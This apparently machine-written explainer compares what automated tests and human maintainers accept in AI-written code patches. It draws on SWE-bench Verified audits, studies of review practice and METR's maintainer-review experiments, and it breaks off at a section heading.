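# What code reviewers reject that test suites accept in AI-written patches

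## Tests, code review and what each can see

Coding agents are AI models that read a code repository (a software project's files and their history), edit the files and run commands to complete a software task. The companies that build these models mostly measure them by running the project's automated tests on each change the agent writes, and count the change as a success if the tests pass. In software projects, a maintainer, a person with authority to accept or refuse changes, also reads each change before it goes in. Maintainers turn down many changes that pass every test, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found when it asked maintainers to review such changes. Some of the refused changes contain bugs that the tests missed. Others work, but touch more code than the task needs or don't follow the project's conventions.

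### How a change enters a shared code base

To change a project, a programmer edits a copy of it. The edits form a patch, or diff, which lists the lines removed from and added to each file. The programmer then opens a pull request to ask the project's maintainers to merge the patch into the official code.

Opening a pull request usually triggers continuous integration, a service that builds the software with the patch applied and runs the project's tests. A test is a short piece of code that calls part of the program with a chosen input and compares the result with the one its writer expected. Many projects also run a linter, a program that checks the code without running it and flags things like unused variables or irregular spacing.

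Reviewers then read the diff and comment on particular lines, and the author replies or uploads a new version. According to *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), this continues until everybody is satisfied or the author gives up on the patch. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, merges a change only after reviewers have approved it and an automated check has confirmed that the software still builds. Inside Google, where Sadowski and colleagues did their research, style checks and tests run before a change can go in, and a developer has to override any failure explicitly. Reviewers see those results as they work, and they approve a change with the letters LGTM, "looks good to me".

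### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, tests AI models on tasks drawn from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) and the pull request that resolved it. Some of the original tasks were unfair or too vague to solve, so OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers reviewing each task, and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. For the next year and a half, announcements of new models regularly included their SWE-bench Verified scores.

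Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, set out what a task contains. The agent gets the repository as it stood before the fix, and the text of the issue. It does not get the golden patch, the human-written patch that the project actually merged, or the tests that came with it. Once the agent has finished, an automated grader applies its patch and runs two sets of tests:

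- fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the fix and must now pass;
- pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass.

The patch has to pass all of them. Nothing else about it enters the score.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes one of the smaller tasks. Django, a framework for building websites, checks each new username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The square brackets permit letters, digits, the underscore and four punctuation marks. The `$` marks the end of the name, but in Python it also matches just before a final line break. The name "alice" followed by an invisible line break therefore gets through, and a site could end up with two accounts that look identical on screen. The golden patch replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text. It makes this change in two places because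 Django has one validator for plain English letters and another for all alphabets.

A fail-to-pass test for this bug calls the validator with a name that ends in a line break and checks for an error. The test fails before the fix, because the validator raises no error, and passes afterward. Pass-to-pass tests cover ordinary valid and invalid names, and would catch a clumsy fix that, for example, also banned the full stop.

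Suppose an agent leaves the pattern unchanged, writes a twenty-line function that checks for line breaks, and pastes a copy into each validator. The same tests pass, but a maintainer would want to know why a one-symbol change had become forty lines. If the agent instead fixes just one of the two validators, the grader will catch the omission only if someone wrote a test for the other.

Brand and Denain report that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour. They also point out that the grader runs only the tests in the files that the original pull request's tests touched, not the project's whole suite. An agent's patch can therefore break something elsewhere in the project and still pass.

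### Tests that accept wrong patches

Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check that particular patch. They have no reason to anticipate every other way of getting the job wrong, so a test suite that works well for one patch can be unreliable for judging other patches for the same task.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, made an early attempt to count the wrong patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. They had a language model write additional tests, ran these on both the golden patch and the agents' patches, and inspected by hand every case where the two behaved differently. In SWE-bench Verified they found 26 tasks with inadequate tests. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed those tests, 92 were wrong. The program that read the test logs also had faults, for instance when a test's name ran over two lines. Correcting it brought the total of wrongly passed patches in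 Verified to 169.

One of their cases comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The issue was a request for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its two inputs, `x` and `y`. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removed the missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the two then had different lengths. The patch passed the project's test, which only used data with gaps in both inputs, but it stops with an error message when only `x` has a gap, as a user's data might.

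*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, suggests that the earlier count of 26 tasks out of 500 was too low. The researchers first traced which lines of a program depend on the patch and generated tests for the lines that no test had reached. They then had a model write deliberately faulty patches that passed all the existing tests, and added tests to catch those. The strengthened tests rejected almost a fifth (2,184 of 11,041) of the previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 of the rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed edge cases.

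The one-fifth figure needs some care because the new tests were themselves too strict at first. In 53 of the 500 tasks, they required some peculiarity of the golden patch, and the researchers revised or removed those tests before counting. *SWE-ABS* presents 53 in 500 as a rate of false rejection, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) objects that this is the share of tasks with bad tests, not the share of good patches that the tests rejected, which nobody has measured. Leaving out the 53 tasks still yields 1,683 rejections, so the finding does not depend on them. Other estimates are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 7.8% of passing patches from three systems were wrong, and another that put wrong but passing patches at 12.75% for a single early agent. These studies covered different agents and differed in how thoroughly they searched for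 bugs, and a more thorough search tends to find more.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI found evidence of this when it investigated why progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed to a rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. At least six experienced engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or task description for 59.4% of these tasks.

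In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required an implementation detail that was not in the issue. OpenAI calls these narrow tests. Its example is a task to add type information to the program diagrams made by pylint, a Python linter. The golden patch adds a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. A patch that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails at the import, before any test runs.

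Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, a pull request to sympy, an algebra library, fixed three separate issues with one function. The benchmark's task description quotes only one of these issues, but the tests cover all three, so agents tended to fix the one described and fail on the other two.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests make such failures more likely. It amounts to about 82 tasks, which would be 16% of the benchmark's 500 if every unaudited task were sound. That is still well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated the year before, based on a hand check of 40 tasks that the leading agents could not solve.

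OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of similar construction, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and software agents and human engineers then examined those. The agents' pipeline marked 200 as broken and the engineers marked 249, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 were broken. The audit again found over-strict tests, missing requirements, and tests with low coverage, which let incomplete fixes through. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Tests in the same benchmark can therefore wrongly reject some patches and wrongly accept others. Both errors arise because the tests in a pull request are written "to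 validate a specific change", in OpenAI's words, and not as a neutral standard for every possible solution.

### Where SWE-bench Verified stands now

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because some of the tests were faulty and because models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions, which are public, in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of the username task, reproduced the issue and the golden patch, including the new pattern and the correct line numbers.

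Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that laboratories still publish scores on Verified or Pro, now with footnotes about memorisation. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 has one that covers both. Other developers have switched to newer tests. The results table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), a model launch from late November, leaves out Verified and Pro and uses tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0.

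SWE-bench Verified is out of date as a ranking of the best current models. It is still useful for comparing tests with reviewers because it provides thousands of agent-written patches with known test results. If anything, contamination should make tests and reviewers seem to agree more than they otherwise would, because a model that remembers the golden patch will submit code that a maintainer has already approved.

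### What human reviewers look for, and what they find

In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They observed 17 developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and classified 570 review comments. Finding defects was the programmers' most common main reason for reviewing code (44%), followed by improving the code in ways unrelated to correctness (39%).

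Only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about small logic errors, such as a missed corner case. Code improvements made up 29%, split almost evenly among better programming practices, removing unnecessary code, and readability. The second most common category was questions and answers about what the change did and why. Bacchelli and Bird think few comments concerned defects because a reviewer has to understand a change thoroughly to find a deep bug in it, but can suggest a better variable name with little understanding. One senior developer recalled reviews in which someone had commented on the formatting and missed a security problem.

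Google's emphasis on readability was deliberate. An early employee who introduced code review there told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to make developers write code that other developers could understand. Finding bugs was a secondary benefit. When the researchers asked 44 engineers about one of their own just-reviewed changes, 2 said the comments had found a bug.

These figures describe comments rather than refusals. A reviewer can ask for five improvements and still merge the patch, and the Google logs include only changes that developers eventually committed. These developers were also colleagues who knew the code base and had usually tested their work. Within those limits, both studies found that reviewers spend much of their effort on matters that ordinary tests don't measure. They also give reason not to treat a reviewer's approval as proof that a patch is correct,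 since reviewers miss bugs too.

### Three reasons for refusing a patch that passes

A maintainer may refuse a test-passing patch because it is wrong and the tests missed the fault. The seaborn patch is a clear example that better tests would have caught. *SWE-ABS* shows that people can write many such tests, at least when they have a golden patch to work from.

A patch may also do everything the issue requires and still break a requirement that the reviewer applies but neither the task description nor the tests state, even if a project guide mentions it. The forty-line repair of the username pattern would be an example. Such requirements include naming, documentation and compatibility with older versions of the software. A project can turn some of them into linter rules or tests, but until it does, meeting them does not help an agent that optimises for passing the tests.

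In other cases the objection concerns the contributor or the process, so rewriting the patch does not help. The maintainers may have no time, they may have wanted a discussion before anyone wrote code, someone else's fix may have arrived first, or the project may not accept AI contributions at all. Such objections also predate coding agents. Sadowski and colleagues cite research on open-source projects in which patch acceptance was associated with social factors such as the reviewer's workload and the author's experience.

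A missed bug is sometimes hard to tell from an unwritten requirement. One Django task in *SWE-ABS* is to change how the framework passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The golden patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches do not, and they fail if a site's settings hold the password as a number. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong, which is reasonable, since the program fails. But the issue, as they summarize it, does not mention numeric passwords, and an auditor using OpenAI's categories might have called a test for them too wide. The classification depends on how much one thinks a competent programmer should have inferred from the request.

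Maintainers can also refuse a patch for several reasons at once, and they do not always state them. A rejection rate therefore counts bugs, unwritten requirements and disputes over process together, and only the reviewers' comments can separate them. The share of patches that pass the original tests but fail stronger ones measures missed bugs and leaves out unwritten requirements almost entirely.

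## What reviewers ask for that tests do not check

Many projects publish guides on what they require of a patch beyond working code. SWE-bench includes tasks from Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn, which both keep their guides in the same repository as their code. An agent working on one of those tasks could therefore read the guide, but it gets no credit for following it.

Google requires three kinds of approval for a change, though one person can often give all of them. According to a Google book chapter on its code reviews, an engineer first confirms that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it. An owner of that part of the code base then confirms that the change belongs there, and someone trained in the programming language's conventions confirms that the code follows them. Tests help with part of the first approval and hardly at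 all with the other two.

### Style and naming

Style rules cover matters such as spacing, line length and naming. A Django function may be named `get_unique_voters` but not `getUniqueVoters`. Formatters, which rewrite code to a fixed layout, settle most questions of spacing without discussion. Under Django's *Coding style*, contributors run the formatter black on every Python file and the linter flake8 to find other problems.

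The Linux kernel has its own style checker, checkpatch. According to the kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, maintainers will reject a patch with basic style violations, probably without reading it. Contributors may leave a violation in place if the code looks better that way and they can justify it.

Tools are much less useful for judging what a name means. One rule in Google's *Style Guides and Rules* is that names should be "as descriptive as possible, within reason". A linter can confirm that `data2` is a permitted name, but it can't detect that the variable holds a list of unpaid invoices. Comments raise the same problem. Google's guide for reviewers, *What to look for in a code review*, recommends comments that explain why code exists, since the code itself usually shows what it does.

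Ignoring style makes code harder for later readers to follow. Google points out that programmers write a piece of code once and may read it hundreds of times. Consistent code is also easier to change in bulk, because a tool can find and update a pattern that everyone writes the same way.

### One purpose per change

Kernel developers want each patch to solve one problem. A bug fix and a speed improvement for the same driver should be two patches, even if the author wrote them together. A patch that moves code from one file to another must not also change that code, so that reviewers can tell the move apart from the edits.

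This makes it easier to trace bugs later. If a fault appeared somewhere in the last thousand patches, a developer can test the version halfway along, discard the half that cannot contain the cause, and repeat. About ten tests are enough to find the faulty patch, and the `git bisect` command automates the search. The kernel has to build and run after every patch for this to work, as *Posting patches* in the Linux kernel documentation explains. The result is also more useful if the faulty patch is small and does only one thing.

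Unrelated edits also make a bug fix harder to undo, so Google tells engineers who are fixing one bug to resist addressing other issues. Django's *Committing code* gives another reason to keep bug fixes separate from new features: the maintainers may need to backport a fix, or copy it to an older release that is still in use.

Reviewers may reject a change for its size alone, according to Google's *Small CLs* (a CL, or changelist, is Google's term for a patch). It says 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large. The number of files matters too, so a 200-line change might be fine in one file but would usually be too large across 50. These are guidelines, since a single logical change sometimes has to touch many files. Changes can also be split into too many patches. The Linux kernel documentation describes a developer who posted edits to a single file as 500 separate patches,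 which other developers disliked.

Reviewers cannot tell from a line count whether each line belongs. scikit-learn's *Contributing* is stricter and requires contributors to leave unrelated lines unchanged and stay within the scope stated in the issue. A reviewer has to understand both the issue and the code to apply this rule. Google's reviewers also watch for over-engineering, which means making code more general than necessary or adding features nobody needs yet. An agent can over-engineer a patch without changing any existing lines.

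### Documentation and changelog entries

When a patch changes what users can do or see, reviewers usually expect the documentation to change too. Django's *Submitting contributions* requires documentation for new features and changes to existing ones. New features and incompatible changes also need an entry in the release notes, but an ordinary bug fix doesn't unless the maintainers will backport it. In scikit-learn, anything likely to affect users needs a changelog entry. A new algorithm also needs a section in the user guide with examples and an explanation of how running time and memory use grow with the data.

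Without these updates, users may learn about a change only when their programs start behaving differently. Old documentation can also mislead them, so *What to look for in a code review* advises reviewers to consider whether a patch that deletes code should delete its documentation.

Software can check that the manual builds without errors and that the patch adds a changelog entry. scikit-learn also runs the code examples in its documentation as tests, which catches examples that no longer work. Someone still has to read the surrounding explanation to see whether it is true.

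### Backward compatibility and deprecation

A library's maintainers cannot see most of the programs that use it. If they rename a function, every program that calls it by the old name will fail after an upgrade. The library's own tests may still pass because the same patch updated them.

Python's written policy on such changes, *PEP 387* (Peterson, 2009), defines a function's name, parameter names, argument order, return values and exceptions (error signals) as public. Names that begin with an underscore are private, and developers can change them at any time. Something is not private merely because it is undocumented.

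Before Python's developers make an incompatible change to a public feature, they deprecate it, which means the old version keeps working but produces a warning. The warning has to last for at least two years, and since 2025 the preferred period has been five. The steering council, Python's governing body, can shorten the period in extreme cases, such as a dangerously insecure feature.

scikit-learn supports old names for two releases. Its guide works through the renaming of a function from `zero_one` to `zero_one_loss`, which also changed the default value of the `normalize` option from false to true. The author keeps a function called `zero_one` that prints a warning and passes its inputs to the new function. It also keeps the old default, so existing programs go on getting the same kind of result. The patch must include a test that the warning appears when it should and at no other time.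 A contributor who knew only that the function needed a better name would probably do none of this.

A tool that compares the public functions and parameters of two versions would catch a careless renaming. It would miss a function that keeps its name and parameters but starts returning kilometres instead of miles. Peterson acknowledges that the policy's definition of incompatibility is not concrete, and people who are unsure can ask the development team or the steering council.

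### Reuse of existing helpers

Large projects have helper functions for recurring jobs, such as cleaning up user input or opening files safely, and reviewers expect new code to call them. When duplicated code has a bug, somebody has to fix every copy. For example, Django's two username validators both needed the same one-symbol fix.

The guides barely mention reusing existing helpers. scikit-learn's guide tells reviewers to ask whether code is "low on redundancy", and Google's tells them to ask whether a change belongs in their code base or in a library. Neither guide lists the helpers, and any such list would soon be out of date. scikit-learn recommends `git grep`, which searches the code for a pattern, but a newcomer first has to guess what the helper might be called.

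Reuse also has limits an outsider might not expect. Importing a third-party library could save a contributor from writing a function, but scikit-learn warns that it is unlikely to accept a new dependency.

Clone detectors can find copied code. They are less likely to detect a new function that does the same job as an existing one but is written differently. An agent may write such a function if it never finds the original.

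### Error handling

Projects have conventions about when code should raise an error, what type of error it should be and how the message should read. Python programmers often use f-strings to insert values into text, but Django bans them from any message that may need translation. Translation software looks up the message in a table, with a placeholder where the value will go. An f-string inserts the value before the lookup, so the software finds no matching entry. The English message still reads correctly, so a test that runs in English would pass.

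Error types also matter to other programs. If a patch makes a function raise a `KeyError` instead of a `ValueError`, programs that catch only `ValueError` will crash. Peterson's policy covers this, but many similar conventions exist only in the surrounding code.

Linters can flag some risky habits, such as catching every possible error and carrying on, but they cannot determine whether carrying on is right for a particular program. A photo viewer can reasonably skip a damaged file, whereas a payroll program that skips a damaged record will leave someone unpaid.

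### Adequate tests

Reviewers judge the tests in a patch as well as the code. Django and scikit-learn both require a bug fix to include a regression test, which must fail on the old code and pass on the new, like SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests. The test guards against later edits that might bring the bug back. On SWE-bench, an agent that writes no tests can still get full marks.

Continuous integration can run a new test on the code before and after the patch. scikit-learn also has an automatic coverage check, which fails if no test runs the newly added lines. However, a test that calls a function and ignores the result still satisfies this check.

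*What to look for in a code review* leaves this problem to people: "Tests do not test themselves". Reviewers should ask whether each test would fail if the code broke. A machine can help by planting faults and checking whether the tests fail, much as Yu and colleagues did to strengthen SWE-bench's tests. A person still has to decide which behaviour is worth testing.

Patches meant to make a program faster also need measurements. Django asks for benchmarks from before and after the change, and the commands reviewers need to repeat them.

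### A commit message that gives the reason

Each change enters the project's history with a commit message, a short description by its author. Django asks authors to explain in the message body why they made the change, because the code already shows what changed. Google's *Writing good CL descriptions* gives "Fix bug" as an example of an inadequate description and says tool-generated changes should meet the same standard as others whenever possible. Chromium suggests that authors imagine an engineer trying to understand the change from its description five years later.

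The Linux kernel's developers also want the commit message to help other groups decide which patches to copy. These groups maintain the versions that most Linux installations run, and they need to know what goes wrong for users and under what circumstances. A contributor should therefore describe the crash or slowdown, and name the earlier change that introduced the bug if it is known.

The rules for commit messages vary between projects. Django's convention is to use the past tense and end the first line with a full stop. In Linux and at Google, the convention is to write an instruction, such as "Delete the old parser". Linux also requires a "Signed-off-by" line, in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code. The Go project's *Commit messages* rules out both the full stop and the "Signed-off-by" line.

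Scripts handle the formatting of commit messages well. Django has one that adds a missing full stop when a maintainer backports a fix. Such scripts cannot check whether a message gives the real reason for the change, and SWE-bench does not collect commit messages.

### An invented patch with five faults

The following example is invented. A Python library reads settings files, and its function `read_size` turns a size such as "10MB" into a number of bytes. A user reports that it crashes when a space follows the value, as in "10MB ". An agent submits this patch, in which a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

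```diff
-def read_size(text, default=0):
+def read_size(text, fallback=0):
     """Convert a size such as "10MB" to bytes."""
+    text = text.strip()
     if text == "":
-        return default
-    return int(text[:-2]) * UNITS[text[-2:]]
+        return fallback
+    try:
+        return int(text[:-2]) * UNITS[text[-2:]]
+    except Exception:
+        return fallback
```

The new second line of code, `text.strip()`, removes the space and fixes the bug. The grader's tests call the function with "10MB ", "10MB" and an empty value, and all of them pass. The patch nevertheless breaks the requirements on scope, compatibility, reuse, error handling and tests. A maintainer might leave these comments:

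1. On `fallback=0`: "The bug has nothing to do with this parameter. Please leave the name alone."
2. On the same line: "This is a public function. Anyone who calls `read_size(value, default=5)` will get an error after upgrading."
3. On `text.strip()`: "Please use `clean_value`, which is at the top of this file. It removes spaces and also any comment after the value, so that `10MB # per user` works."
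4. On `except Exception`: "If someone types `10MX`, this quietly returns 0 and their users can't upload anything. Our other functions raise an error for a bad value."
5. On the whole patch: "Please add a test for the trailing space."

The third and fourth faults make each other worse. `strip` leaves the comment in place, so the patched function cannot parse `10MB # per user`. Because the function catches every error, it then returns 0 without reporting the failure. Before the patch, the same line would at least have caused a visible crash.

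The corrected patch adds one line to the function and a test:

```diff
 def read_size(text, default=0):
     """Convert a size such as "10MB" to bytes."""
+    text = clean_value(text)
     if text == "":
         return default
     return int(text[:-2]) * UNITS[text[-2:]]

+def test_read_size_ignores_trailing_space():
+    assert read_size("10MB ") == 10_000_000
```

The grader gives both patches the same score. Better tests could have caught the renamed parameter, the hidden error, and the failure on comments, although the user's report never mentions comments. Ordinary tests would not detect an unnecessary edit or a missing test.

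### When requirements conflict

Suppose five other functions in the same library also don't call `clean_value`. Adding the call only inside `read_size` keeps the patch small. Cleaning every value once, when the library loads the file, would fix the root cause, but it would change more code and might affect users who had no complaint.

The guides partly resolve the conflict between fixing a root cause and keeping a patch small. Kernel developers accept a large patch as long as it makes one logical change, so a root-cause fix can be long without breaking their rule. If the fix requires reorganising code first, Google usually wants that as a separate change, although small cleanups such as renaming a local variable can go in with the fix. Django similarly asks contributors to commit a supporting change to a library before the feature that depends on it. SWE-bench grades a single combined patch,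 so an agent gains nothing there by splitting up its work.

Someone still has to decide whether the project wants the deeper fix. scikit-learn tries to settle this before anyone writes code by telling contributors not to open a pull request until discussion of the issue has produced an explicit plan. An agent given only the issue's opening text may lack the plan the maintainers agreed on.

Compatibility can conflict with correctness, because somebody may rely on the behaviour that a bug fix changes. Peterson allows for "reasonable bug fixes" without defining them. Projects also differ over what to do when existing code breaks the style guide, so two reviewers could reasonably ask for opposite changes to the same line. At Google, a rule in the guide takes priority over the surrounding code. Django treats PEP 8, Python's general style guide, as only a guide and makes respect for the surrounding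 code a primary goal.

Reviewers do not have to insist on everything they ask for. Google's *Code Review Developer Guide* tells them to approve a change that improves the code base even if it isn't perfect, and to mark optional suggestions "Nit:", short for nitpick. scikit-learn's guidelines include the same label, with the caveat that the line between a real improvement and a nit isn't always clear. Django's maintainers sometimes tidy up a contributor's commits themselves. When author and reviewer cannot agree, Google's guide recommends seeking consensus first, then taking the question to the wider team or a manager. The guides are therefore good evidence of what reviewers may ask for but weak evidence of what leads them to reject a patch, which only decisions on actual patches can show.

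### How far a machine can check each requirement

The table is ordered roughly from most to least checkable. It covers conventional tools, which apply fixed rules. A language model can attempt the items in the last column, but its judgement may be wrong.

| Requirement | What a conventional tool can check | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting and the form of names | Nearly everything, using a formatter and a linter | Whether an exception would read better |
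| Adequate tests | Whether a new test fails on the old code and passes on the new; which lines the tests run | Whether the tests check the behaviour that matters |
| Backward compatibility | Removed or renamed public functions and parameters, using an interface comparison | Whether a change in behaviour will harm users |
| Documentation and changelog | Whether the manual builds, its examples run and the changelog has a new entry | Whether the text is accurate and sufficient |
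| Error handling | Known risky patterns, such as catching every error | Whether the program should stop or carry on |
| One purpose per change | The number of lines and files | Whether each edit serves the purpose |
| Commit message | Length, punctuation and required lines | Whether it gives the real reason |
| Reuse of helpers | Copied passages | Whether a suitable helper already exists |
| Choice of names | Very little | Whether a reader will understand them |

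## Experiments in which people review test-passing patches

Researchers can study why reviewers reject working code by giving people patches that have passed the tests and asking whether they would merge them. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 describes a small trial in which METR's own staff reviewed the patches. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, which METR published in March 2026, describes a larger experiment with maintainers as the reviewers.

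### Fifteen patches, none mergeable

The 2025 trial used 18 issues from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000. Maintainers had already solved these issues in an earlier study of developers' productivity, so METR knew how long each had taken. The times ranged from 20 minutes to four hours and averaged 1.3 hours.

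Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted each issue several times in a simple agent setup. It could not see the tests that came with the human solution. The researchers excluded a few runs in which it found that solution on GitHub. It passed all the tests in 38% of the remaining runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

The staff then picked one run per issue at random and had time to review 15. Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, and none was mergeable.

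| Fault | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed them (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Inadequate tests | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Linting, formatting or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 2 | 7 |

Two of the issues needed no documentation. The faults outside core functionality were about as common in the patches that passed the tests as in those that failed.

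The instructions to the agent explain some of this. They did not mention the project's documentation, and they told the agent to test its work but did not tell it to add tests to the project's test suite. A newcomer who looked at neighbouring files would have seen that the project expected both documentation and tests. The instructions did tell the agent to run any linting steps it found, yet three of the four passing patches had linting, formatting or type errors.

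METR staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing patches mergeable, about a third of the average time a maintainer had taken to resolve an issue from scratch. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes. The staff made these estimates by comparing each patch with the human-written one, and call them very rough.

Four patches are too few to estimate how often test-passing patches are unmergeable. If half of all test-passing patches were mergeable, a random sample of four would include no mergeable ones about 6% of the time. The reviewers weren't maintainers of either project, and both projects are large and strict about documentation and tests. The trial is more useful for its examples, because the researchers published the agent's code next to the human's.

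### Two versions of `sliceGraphemeClusters`

One stdlib-js issue asked for a function that extracts part of a text without splitting any characters. A grapheme cluster is what a reader sees as one character. The emoji of a family of four is one cluster, but the computer stores it as four people joined by invisible characters, and JavaScript's built-in `slice` can split it. The new function, `sliceGraphemeClusters`, counts in clusters. If the text is a tulip emoji, a pizza emoji and a pointing hand emoji, slicing from position 1 to position 2 returns the pizza, since counting starts at zero.

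The human author began by calling `numGraphemeClusters`, a function that the library already had for counting clusters. The agent wrote a helper of its own, `findAllBreaks`, which lists the places where one cluster ends and the next begins. It then worked out the count from that list:

```js
breaks = findAllBreaks( str );
count = breaks.length + 1;
if ( count === 0 ) {
	return '';
}
```

The last three lines can never do anything, because a list cannot have fewer than zero entries and so `count` is always at least 1. The agent's version also opens with three type checks on its inputs, which METR considered redundant.

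Both versions return the same results on valid input, and the agent's version passed all 26 tests. The reviewers still marked it down for inadequate tests, documentation, formatting and general quality. The issue linked to a related module but did not mention `numGraphemeClusters`, so the agent would have had to look for it. This example falls under the requirement to reuse existing helpers.

It was also one of the easiest patches to repair, at an estimated 15 minutes. A patch for another stdlib-js function, `forEach`, would have taken 30, although the reviewers found nothing wrong with its core behaviour. A patch for hypothesis that behaved wrongly and failed two tests would have taken 20. In these three cases, the test result was a poor guide to how much work was left.

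The `forEach` patch also raised a question the reviewers could not settle. The function runs a given piece of code on every item in a list. The agent's version then returns the list, while the human's returns nothing, and the two versions treat gaps in the list differently. The issue doesn't specify what the function should return or how it should treat gaps, and the tests don't check either behaviour.

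### Blind review by maintainers

For the 2026 experiment, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (which builds documentation websites) and one from pytest (which runs Python tests). Their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from existing runs by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models. Five models wrote them: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

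The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects from before each fix. They also reviewed 47 golden patches, a random half of those for the 95 issues, mixed in with the others. The researchers told them that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable.

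The researchers asked maintainers to review the patches exactly as they would in real life, with two exceptions. Continuous integration would not run on such old code, so the maintainers had no linter or test results and had to trust that the patches had passed an automated grader. The researchers also told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. This second exception favours the agents, since all four passing patches in the 2025 trial had inadequate tests. The researchers also deleted stray debugging files that the agents had left.

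Patches that failed the benchmark's tests counted as rejected without a review. To check for valid patches among them, maintainers looked at 31, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. (The 31 seem to be part of the 296, because the five models' test-passing patches add up to 265.) Correcting for a rate of 1 in 27 hardly changed the results, but the 31 were not a random sample, and OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests that valid patches fail the tests more often than that.

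In the experiment, tests and maintainers judged the same patches, and every patch got a verdict. Records of real pull requests cannot provide this comparison, because contributors choose which patches to submit and maintainers refuse some for reasons unrelated to the code. Those reasons did not apply in the experiment. The human patches in the same queue also let the researchers measure how strict the reviewers were.

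### The golden baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the golden patches, though all of them had passed the tests and been merged into the projects. METR calls this figure the golden baseline and divides each agent's acceptance rate by it. An agent whose patches were all good enough to merge would score 68% with these reviewers, so a score of 68% should count as 100%. An agent with a raw acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50% (34 ÷ 0.68).

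After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. One can work out the underlying averages from these two numbers. Let *t* be the share of issues on which an agent passes the tests, and *m* the share on which a maintainer accepts its patch:

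- *t* − *m* = 34.9
- *t* − *m* ÷ 0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *m* ÷ 0.68 − *m* = 10.7, so *m* is about 23 and *t* is about 58. The average agent therefore passed the tests on about 58 of 100 issues and satisfied a maintainer on about 23, or 33 after the adjustment. Maintainers rejected about 60% of the patches that passed the tests, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. METR rounds the adjusted figure to "roughly half".

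The baseline is uncertain because it comes from 47 patches, and the published margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. Given sampling error alone, maintainers' true acceptance rate for golden patches could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap would be about 15 points at the low end of that range and 29 at the high end. It would disappear only if the true rate were as low as 40%.

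Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should have refused. If they sometimes do, the true share of mergeable agent patches is lower than the adjusted rate.

Maintainers rejected some golden patches, but on average they rated golden patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. The researchers take this as a sign that personal judgement matters most in the final details, so they tried a looser standard that counted a patch as successful if its reviewer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Under this standard, the agents' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test-based scores.

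### How often reviewers disagree

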